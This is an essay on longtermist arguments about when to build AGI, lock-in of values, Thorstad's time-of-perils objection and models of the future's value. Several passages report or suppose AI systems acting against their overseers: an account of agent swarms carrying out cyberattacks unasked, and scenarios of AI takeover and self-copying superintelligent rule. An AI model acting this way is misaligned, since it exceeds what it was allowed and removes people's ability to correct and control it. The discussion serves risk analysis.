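In his 2026 paper, Bostrom builds this kind of reasoning into a series of models. He prefers to compare AGI to a dangerous operation that a heart patient must decide whether and when to have. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline to play go on living, whereas everyone alive today will die of something.

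His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. The limit is this high almost entirely because he assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

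Few people would take a 97% chance of death for the sake of a higher average, and launching now is not the only alternative to never launching. Bostrom's second model therefore asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of an immediate launch, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waiting times:

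| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the column headings are shares of the remaining risk. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and safety work reduces it at a slow to moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if the work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

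The table probably makes short delays look more harmful than they are. Bostrom gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which matches their remaining life expectancy. But this is more than three times the actual death rate, because most people die late in life. Putting the actual rate of 0.75% into his formula lengthens the 8-month wait in the second row to about 11 years. That is too long, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged, but it shows how sensitive the result is to the assumed death rate.

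In later versions of the model, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the waits, and so does allowing for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Expecting a much better life after AGI shortens them. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally does too, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly handled pause could do harm, for instance by pushing development into military programmes or by becoming a permanent ban.

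Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom's conclusion is narrower, because the paper shows only what follows if possible future people don't count. He did not retract his 2003 argument. When he posted the paper on a discussion forum, he explained that he had also planned to analyse timing in terms of reducing existential risk, but had set that aside because of the length. Anyone who gives possible future people even modest weight in proportion to their numbers still reaches his 2003 conclusion.

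### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Chad Jones reached more cautious conclusions by asking how much risk extra wealth is worth. In the simple model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10%, but carries a fixed chance δ of ending human existence. Society chooses how many years to run it, and survivors keep the higher consumption permanently. The best time to stop is when

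v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption. In the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6. It goes up as people get richer, because money means less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

If δ is 1%, society should run the AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

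| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, g / δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration, so we can't use his model to decide whether to build AGI. But it shows why the promise of enormous wealth may justify little risk. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. On his figures, infinite consumption would raise it only from 6 to 7, which would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven.

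Jones finds an exception if AI also reduces mortality. Large existential risks can then become acceptable, because the benefit and the loss are both measured in years of life. This is why Bostrom's patients, who stand to gain centuries of life, accept much more risk than Jones's consumers.

The size of the future population has no effect on Jones's answer. Future people lose everything if the world ends, but they also share the extra wealth if it survives, so their number cancels out. Their number does matter in Bostrom's 2003 argument, because a cautious civilisation there gets the same benefits slightly later, whereas Jones's society can get the extra growth only by taking the risk. Which model fits AGI better depends on whether waiting can make it safer. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. Houlden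 corrected an error in his code in August 2025, and the new results included some cases where a pause was best.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026, leading AI developers began to call for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave two main reasons. He wrote that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and he pointed to cyberattacks that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

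A slowdown of that length is easy to justify without longtermism. On the rough count of present lives, a two-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by at least 1.5 percentage points. *After the Crazy Weekend* (2026, in Hebrew), from the Israeli news site ynet, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said even a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. If two years of work reduced a 10% risk to 8%, the delay would be justified.

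Amodei's stated concerns are loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, none of which depends on there being astronomical numbers of future people. He also recognizes that delay would harm people alive today. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation to test frontier models and limit the speed of development.

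Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. If this made AGI arrive six weeks later, about 7 million people would die in the meantime, and the risk would have to fall by roughly 0.09 percentage points to offset those deaths. But Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so one company's delay may hardly change when AGI arrives. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that outsiders cannot check whether the postponement happened.

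On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Their *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it, and says they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. Neither of the speed-against-safety calculations supports this preference. On the total view, never building superintelligence could itself be an existential catastrophe, if humanity needs it to reach most of its potential. On the person-affecting view, everyone alive today would still die of the usual causes. Altman and Brockman treat human control as valuable for its own sake, or at least as something not to be traded for longer lives or larger populations.

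Moral views matter much more when the proposed delay is long. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how hard alignment is. But a ten-year delay would lead to about 620 million deaths on the rough count, so for someone who cares only about people alive today, it would have to lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If that person puts the risk at 5%, they should reject the delay however well the decade's research goes. On the total view, if other dangers are small enough to ignore, the same delay needs to lower the risk by only one in 100 million.

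## Why AGI is thought to settle the long-run future

Putting safety so far ahead of speed makes sense only if the outcome of building AGI is permanent. Engineers can replace a bad bridge, so its first design doesn't settle the long-run future. Longtermists think AGI is different for two reasons. It would quickly bring space settlement and digital people within reach, perhaps within decades. It would also give whoever is in control at the time the means to make their values last.

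### Bringing the future forward

MacAskill argues for both claims in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. He thinks AGI would more likely than not lead to explosive technological progress, with many decisive inventions arriving within years or decades. Space settlement could follow surprisingly soon, since launching probes would take very little of the sun's output, as Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated. The probes would build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions, so their senders could claim a star system long before deciding what to do with it.

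The speed of space settlement matters because it determines who makes the decisions. If settlement came ten thousand years after AGI, hundreds of generations would have a say first. If it came thirty years after, the people and AIs in power when AGI arrived might also be the ones who divided up the galaxy.

### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the worry that later events will swamp the effects of whatever people do today. They accept the hypothesis for some decisions, but answer it for others by pointing to persistent states. A persistent state is a set of possible states of the world that, once entered, the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. Present choices have lasting effects if the world might soon enter one of several persistent states, these differ greatly in value, and someone can now change the odds of which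 one it enters.

A civilisation can change a great deal while staying within one region. For example, it could keep the same constitution for a billion years while its fashions and governments changed many times.

Even human extinction, seemingly the clearest case, might not settle the long-run future, because another civilisation could replace humanity. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill says that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. That leaves perhaps a one-in-four chance that the region would stay empty. If the replacements would be about as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth roughly 75% less than it first appears.

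Civilisation could continue under AI control after a takeover. Greaves and MacAskill describe a ruling superintelligence that could monitor all of society, copy itself as easily as any other software and never grow old. Its control could last as long as civilisation did, and different goals in the AI would produce different persistent states.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most careful definition of lock-in, and MacAskill draws heavily on their work. Under this definition, a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Values lock in globally when powerful actors hold only a small part of the range of values they might have ended up with, and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

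Lock-in here means ruling out many possible futures, which is looser than everyday talk of lock-in suggests. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after building aligned superintelligence, that could count as lock-in even if the country's system of government later changed repeatedly. Forethought's essay favours this approach partly because it covers rulers who could change society at any time but never will. The drawback is that lock-in becomes a matter of degree, with no clear line between it and other lasting effects. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover, which would leave a great deal still open in 2100.

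### How AGI could make values last

Rulers have always wanted to control the future, and they have failed partly because they died, could not choose the values of the next generation and could not trust institutions to carry out their wishes. AGI could remove all of these limits. MacAskill summarises the method that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose for institutions, using a dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely:

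1. It aligns an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It lets this AGI run the country, or designs all police and military AIs to obey the constitution and consult the AGI about unclear cases.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that AGIs that have gone on learning still have the goals they started with.

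No human institution has an equivalent of the last step. MacAskill compares it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two rival powers could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's police and military AIs were loyal to it. This would require much better tools for reading an AI's goals from its weights than exist today.

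Individual minds could last as well. Digital people would not age, and medicine might stop biological people from ageing. Most new beings would probably be AIs, whose preferences their designers could choose. A dictator could therefore rule a population that sincerely supported him, and would not need to spy on it. If moral progress depends on each generation's freedom to disagree with its parents, even well-meaning people could end it by designing children who share the norms of the day. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot, for instance, could make his faith immune to evidence.

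Other changes would remove the shocks that have brought down past regimes. Once society had discovered every important technology, no new invention could upset the balance of power. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without one, borders might stop moving if defence became much easier than attack, as MacAskill thinks it could for star systems. Whoever first acquired a star system could then keep it indefinitely, so how people divided them up would matter a great deal. Letting the first to arrive claim a system would favour the groups that were most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest.

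A regime wouldn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then use those to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Some invented odds show why the lengthening periods matter. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the leaders have about a 25% chance of completing the 27 steps needed to pass a billion years. If the periods stayed at 10 years, even a 99% chance of success each time would give the regime only a 37% chance of reaching its thousandth year.

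### Doubts about lock-in

An obvious reason to doubt that AGI would settle the long-run future is that nothing has done so before, since empires, religions and constitutions have all changed or collapsed. Forethought's essay compares history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly while the wheel spins but still ends up in a slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval is compatible with a stable future, but it assumes that there are stable states for history to settle into. The argument therefore rests on the claims that death, technological surprise and foreign conquest caused much of the upheaval, and that AGI could end each of them.

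That argument depends heavily on technical alignment. An AGI that enforces a constitution for a million years has to be far more reliable than one that runs a factory for ten, because a small chance of error each century adds up. Checking the AGI against the original would catch drift in its goals, but it wouldn't settle what the constitution means in a case nobody foresaw, such as whether a thousand copies of one digital person get a thousand votes. Even Madison and Hamilton, who helped write the US Constitution, disagreed over whether it allowed a national bank.

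The military assumption is also open to question. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage that later weapons took away, and nobody knows which side the most advanced technology would favour. If it favoured attackers, the first division of the stars would not last. But one power might then conquer all the others, which could also produce lock-in.

People who could lock in their values permanently might choose not to. Even a global dictator could give up power or think hard about his values. But MacAskill expects some to try, because purges and power grabs are common in history and because anyone who values anything has a reason to stay in power to protect it. Committed liberals, for example, might reason that leaving the future open risks a fascist takeover. His argument is persuasive that some people would want lock-in, but rivals who want to lock in different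 values may stop one another.

Finally, knowing that an effect will last is useful only if we can also predict whether it will be good. Someone might be sure that American or Chinese dominance would shape the next billion years and have no idea which would be better. MacAskill includes this predictability in his definition of what longtermists should look for, and he uses it against sceptics who think extinction and AI takeover are the only lasting outcomes worth influencing. These sceptics already judge one civilisation worse than another when they say AI takeover is bad in the long run, so they can't reject all comparisons between human-run futures as hopeless.

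### Thorstad's objection

A civilisation has to survive for its values to last. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses this point against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. Thorstad argues that such high figures weaken the case for action, although most people suppose they strengthen it. He accepts expected value and the total view for the sake of argument.

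His first model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r, and that any catastrophe means extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999. Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk without changing the risk in later centuries:

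1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r) / r for the later ones, which comes to v / r.
3. The gain is f × r × v / r = f × v.

The value of removing all of the risk does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk means there is more to remove, but it also means humanity is more likely to die out soon afterwards. Removing all of a 20% risk adds one century's worth of value, the same as removing all of a 0.1% risk.

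Extinction risk in later centuries makes a big difference to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety. On their restricted figure of 10^14 future lives, a $100 donation does as much good as saving 100 lives. Suppose instead that each century brings 10^10 lives and a 20% risk of extinction. Surviving this century then adds 5 × 10^10 lives in expectation. The same donation, which lowers this century's risk by one in a trillion, would save 0.05 lives in expectation, only twice the 0.025 they estimate for spending the money on bednets.

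*High risk, low reward* shows that even cutting every century's risk by 90%, from 20% to 2%, adds only 45 centuries. Thorstad also considers cases in which later centuries are worth more. If a century's value rises in proportion to its number, counting from the present one, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk adds half of what the present century is worth. If value rises with the square of the number, the gain is 4.5 present centuries. If it rises with the cube, as it might if settlers spread out in all directions at a steady speed (a case modelled by the philosopher Christian Tarsney), the gain is about 60. At a risk of 0.02% per century, the same three kinds of growth give gains of 500, 5 million and 75 billion. Growth therefore strengthens the case much more when the assumed risk is low.

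But AGI could bring a sudden jump in population, which those growth curves leave out. Suppose that the population stays at 10^10 this century and then leaps to 10^19, Newberry's figure for the Solar System, while the risk stays at 20% per century forever. If humanity survives this century, it can expect four more on average, each with a billion times the present population. Removing this century's risk would then be worth about 800 million present centuries, even though later risk is unchanged. Thorstad points out that the argument works only if expansion starts soon. He doubts that it will, because demographers project a shrinking population and because settlers would need to be unusually keen on expansion to keep spreading in every direction. His objection is strongest against people who expect high risk without rapid settlement.

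For everyone else who thinks the risk is high, he considers the best way out to be the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will drop to a low level and stay there. If the danger lasts N centuries and the risk afterwards is s per century, the gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s) / s

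The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and can never exceed one century. Nearly all the value comes from the second, which covers the safe period. With r at 20%, one century of danger and a later risk of 0.1%, removing all of this century's risk adds 0.2 + 0.2 × 999, or 200 centuries. The formula gives these gains, in centuries, for other cases:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
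|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2 centuries | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 centuries | 9 | 83 | 820 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 28 | 269 |
| 20 centuries | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| 50 centuries | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the longtermist case to work, the danger must end fairly soon and the later risk must be very low. Thorstad illustrates this with two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk only for a weekend and should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever he does, and would do better to enjoy the time he has left.

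### Whether aligned AGI would end the danger

Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. One is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united, as Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. If they merged, the resulting actor would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as each country does now, which is far too small a change to produce the fall in risk that pessimists need.

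Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to show that richer societies could drive existential risk towards zero, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. But the model ties risk to consumption, whereas pessimists worry mainly about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

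The third reason is that settling space would do little to protect humanity from a superintelligence, because one that had taken over Earth could easily take over a colony on Mars too. Settlement would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only about one in 10,000 over the next century.

The remaining reason appeals to AI, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote because a proper answer would take more space than one paper allows. In an earlier version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he likewise claimed only that the reasons that don't appeal to AI are too weak. His work therefore doesn't refute the longtermist case for alignment, but for people who think current risk is high, it makes that case depend much more on what they believe about AI.

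In a list quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's *time of perils* entry, Carl Shulman says existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He thinks wealth and technology would make humanity immune to natural disasters, and space settlement would protect it from local ones. Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, among many other dangers, and AI police could enforce the same treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He also expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable situation.

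Surviving the arrival of AGI would secure the long-run future only if AGI also reduced the other dangers. Suppose that 15 percentage points of this century's 20% risk come from AGI, which humanity has to get through only once, and the other 5 come from dangers that return every century. With a 5% risk each century, the expected future after AGI would be worth 20 centuries, so removing the AGI risk would gain only 0.15 × 20, or 3 centuries.

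Aligned AGI could end the time of perils only with a good deal of power. One company's obedient AGI doesn't stop another company from building a disobedient one, or a terrorist group from designing a virus. Someone would have to use aligned AI to police dangerous technology everywhere, or to give defenders a lasting advantage over attackers. Shulman's treaty enforcers closely resemble the AGI that guards a constitution in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's scheme, so any reason to doubt that lock-in would work is also a reason to doubt that safety would last. And a regime that could keep tight control of weapons for billions of years could probably keep its other policies in place too. If AGI ends the time of perils this way, it may also settle many questions of value before anyone has thought them through.

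The largest population estimates require an enormous fall in risk. At a constant risk of 0.1% per century, civilisation would last about 100,000 years on average. Lasting a million years on Earth requires a risk of about one in 10,000 per century, and Newberry's ten trillion years in the Milky Way requires one in 100 billion. But no regime would have to reach that level at once. If the risk started at 10% and halved every century, civilisation would have about an 81% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Long-run survival therefore depends on whether the risk would keep falling. Technological maturity gives some reason to think it would, because new inventions would eventually stop adding new dangers.

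Risk may also stay high in the very cases where safety work makes a difference. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) repeats Philip Trammell's point that a world that needs saving is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in the long run. If alignment work prevents a disaster in 2035 that a more sensible civilisation would never have come close to, the less sensible one that survives still has to face the risks of 2045. Estimates of the value of preventing the disaster will therefore be too high if they assume the survivors have an average future.

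Longtermists don't have to be confident that risk will fall, though. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. Suppose that someone gives only a 1% chance to extinction risk being 20% this century and one in 10 million per century afterwards. Removing this century's risk would still add about 20,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, almost all of them from that 1% chance. Thorstad's model weakens the longtermist case most for people who are nearly certain that the danger will continue, and few people have good grounds for such certainty. However, this reply again makes the case rely on unlikely, enormous futures, which many critics distrust.

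The same reply cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that Nicholas Stern's figure for constant risk, 0.1% a year, is at least ten times too high. At Ng's rate, the risk is about 1% per century, and each percentage point removed is worth roughly ten times as much as at Stern's. This strengthens the case for reducing risk, but the future would still be far from astronomical without a further fall in risk or a jump in population.

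### How fast AI could improve itself

Many accounts of AGI's two roles assume that AI will improve itself quickly. Thorstad criticises the strongest form of this assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which is that self-improving systems will soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Each round of improvement is supposed to leave the system better equipped for the next, as Harris explains in a summary of the paper. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on insufficiently supported assumptions about growth, and that its leading philosophical defences, by David Chalmers in 2010 and Bostrom in 2014, fail to overcome the reasons for doubt.

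Self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose an AI takes 12 months to double its own ability. If each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, the AI would complete any number of doublings within 24 months, unless it ran into a physical limit. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer, because the easy discoveries come first, ten doublings take about 33 years. Amodei's statement in 2026 that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development is therefore evidence for self-improvement, but it doesn't show which of these paths AI is on. That depends on whether gains in research ability outpace the growing difficulty of the research.

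Whether progress accelerates or slows greatly affects the concentration of power. According to Forethought's essay, even a small lead could quickly become decisive during an intelligence explosion. In the accelerating example, a rival six months behind would have completed only two doublings as the leader approached the 24-month mark. In the slowing example, the tenth doubling takes more than seven years, so a six-month lead would matter very little, and several powers would probably have systems of similar ability.

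Much of the argument for lock-in holds even if Thorstad is right about an intelligence explosion. Copying an AI's weights and using it to enforce a constitution require AGI, but not a system thousands of times more intelligent than people. Several countries could each lock in their own values or bind one another by treaty. Slower progress doesn't defeat the time of perils hypothesis either. In the table above, stretching the dangerous period from one century to five lowers the gain from 200 centuries to 83 when the later risk is 0.1%. Slow progress is a bigger problem for the claim that people alive today will see the decisive events, and it weakens the reply to Thorstad that relies on a sudden jump in population.

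Forecasts of when AGI will arrive bear on the same claim. MacAskill's August 2025 essay cites forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website, that gave AGI (on one definition) a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. The remaining 10% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century hardly changes the expected value of the long-run future. A late arrival matters more to someone choosing a career now. If AGI came in 2090, later researchers would have decades to redo today's alignment work on systems much closer to AGI, and today's researchers would have much less influence on the outcome than the argument suggests.

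## Which values the future would be aligned with

An AGI that can keep a constitution in force for a billion years can also preserve a tyrant's ideology for that long. In Greaves and MacAskill's entrenchment scenario, an autocrat leaves control of society to an AI successor that shares his goals, so the future may be worth very little even though technical alignment has succeeded completely.

V_A, the value of a future in which technical alignment succeeds, is an average over the tyrant's empire and everything else people might do with obedient AI. If the best feasible future is worth 100, and there is a 20% chance of a permanent tyranny worth 0 and an 80% chance of a future worth 50, then V_A is 40. Ruling out the tyranny would add 10 points, whereas raising the other futures to 100 would add 40. So the value of a future without a tyrant matters a great deal, and MacAskill thinks it is probably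 nearer to 10 than to 50.

### Surviving times Flourishing

MacAskill estimates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers:

value = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best feasible future, which he places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Extinction is worth 0. He thinks Surviving is above 80% and Flourishing below 10%, and uses those round figures to compare the two problems:

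1. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise Surviving by 20 percentage points. Each point buys a future worth 10% of the best, so the gain is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value.
2. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise Flourishing by 90 points, with an 80% chance of being around to benefit. The gain is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.
3. Dividing 72 by 2 gives 36.

On these figures, raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. For other inputs, the ratio is

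[S / (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) / F]

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from solving Flourishing ÷ gain from solving Surviving | Gain from one extra point of Flourishing ÷ one extra point of Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 9 | 5 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 | 99 |

Flourishing is the bigger problem whenever its percentage is lower than the one for survival. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 90%, and who shares MacAskill's view of Flourishing, would consider the two problems equal in size. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement that sets out the model formally, gives 1.9 to 9,801 as the reasonable range for the ratio of the Flourishing problem to the survival problem, and estimates it at about 100.

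A low score for Flourishing also reduces the value of alignment work. If V_U is zero, as MacAskill roughly assumes, a V_A of 10 makes that work a tenth as valuable as a V_A of 100 would. A factor of ten hardly affects the comparison with malaria nets, because the population estimates are so large, but it could easily change how alignment ranks against other longtermist work.

The two factors may also be connected, if Trammell is right that a world that needs saving is likely to be badly run. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely kinds of world. In the well-run one, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run one, Flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but 95% of the catastrophes that safety work could prevent happen in the badly run world. A rescued world therefore has an expected Flourishing of only 1.9%, which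 raises the ratio from 36 to about 185. However, if AI algorithms could become far more efficient, faster progress would make a takeover more likely, while a civilisation that survived could create more value with the same computers.

### How a utopia could fall short

A world could score 10% and still be one that most people would be delighted to live in. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or beyond it, and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

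Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, so to claim that the common-sense utopia scores under 10% is to claim that a 10% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of that utopia. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of their essay, acknowledges that intuition strongly favours the guarantee but argues that this intuition is mistaken.

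A utopia could miss most of the value the future could hold because it is too small. If happy lives add value, as they do on the total view, a hundred billion people is a tiny population for a civilisation that could fill galaxies. Nobody living in the utopia would notice the loss, because the missing people would never have existed. The utopia might also misjudge what makes a life go well. Filling space with minds in permanent bliss would be a disaster if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, while devoting it to rich, striving lives would waste most of its potential if only pleasure counts.

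Digital people raise a similar difficulty. Treating them as property might wrong them even if they enjoyed their work. But if they had full voting rights, they would soon gain control, because they could multiply much faster than biological people. That could also be a great loss if something about human values is especially important.

Dividing up space looks just as hazardous, because no division is safe on every moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first wave of settlement to claim nearly all the resources civilisation will ever have. If star systems go to whoever reaches them first, a few people could own almost everything. Equal shares for everyone alive at the time would avoid that, but many people would have no use for a galaxy, and some would use theirs to do harm. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, which would be a terrible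 waste to anyone who values flourishing lives over barren rock.

History gives some support to this pessimism. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong. Today tens of billions of farmed animals a year lead miserable lives. These examples show that grave moral errors are common and hard to notice, but not that an error typically eliminates nine-tenths of what a society could have achieved.

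Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so moderate flaws in each can together cause a large loss. If a civilisation scores 60% on each of five factors, averaging them gives 60%, but multiplying them gives 0.6^5, or about 8%. With ten factors, the product is about 0.6%. They compare this to a person who has everything but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. That person's life may be closer in quality to an average life than to the best one.

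In their toy model, a future's value is the product of five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average value is about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, so the average future is worth about 6.5% as much, close to MacAskill's figure for Flourishing. But this result depends on independence. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the average would be 1/6 and the 99.9th percentile close to 1, which would put Flourishing at about 17%. Some correlation seems likely, since a society wise enough to treat digital people well might also be good at allocating galaxies.

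### Easygoing and fussy moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if many likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if very few do. They argue that nearly all plausible views are fussy. They begin with views on which value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, as the total view is usually understood. By their count, civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies, so on these views a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

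On such a view, filling the galaxies would not be enough, because some uses of matter and energy may produce far more value than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite surveys in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's ratings of their own memories are weak evidence about what a digital mind could feel. But there are so many possible minds that it would be surprising if the first design people settled on came close to the best.

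Other philosophers think value has an upper limit, partly because an unlimited view would trade the common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. A limit sounds as if it should make great futures easier to reach, but much depends on what it applies to:

- The value of the whole universe. The universe is so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that levels off looks like a straight line, so the view is as fussy in practice as one without a limit.
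- Humanity's contribution, with good and bad things counted separately. If one happy solar system gets halfway to the upper limit, one miserable solar system may get halfway to an equal lower limit. A civilisation with about 10^22 star systems could then lose half its value because one of them was full of suffering.
- Humanity's contribution, with bad things subtracted from good ones before the limit applies. The miserable system now makes almost no difference, and great futures become easy to reach.

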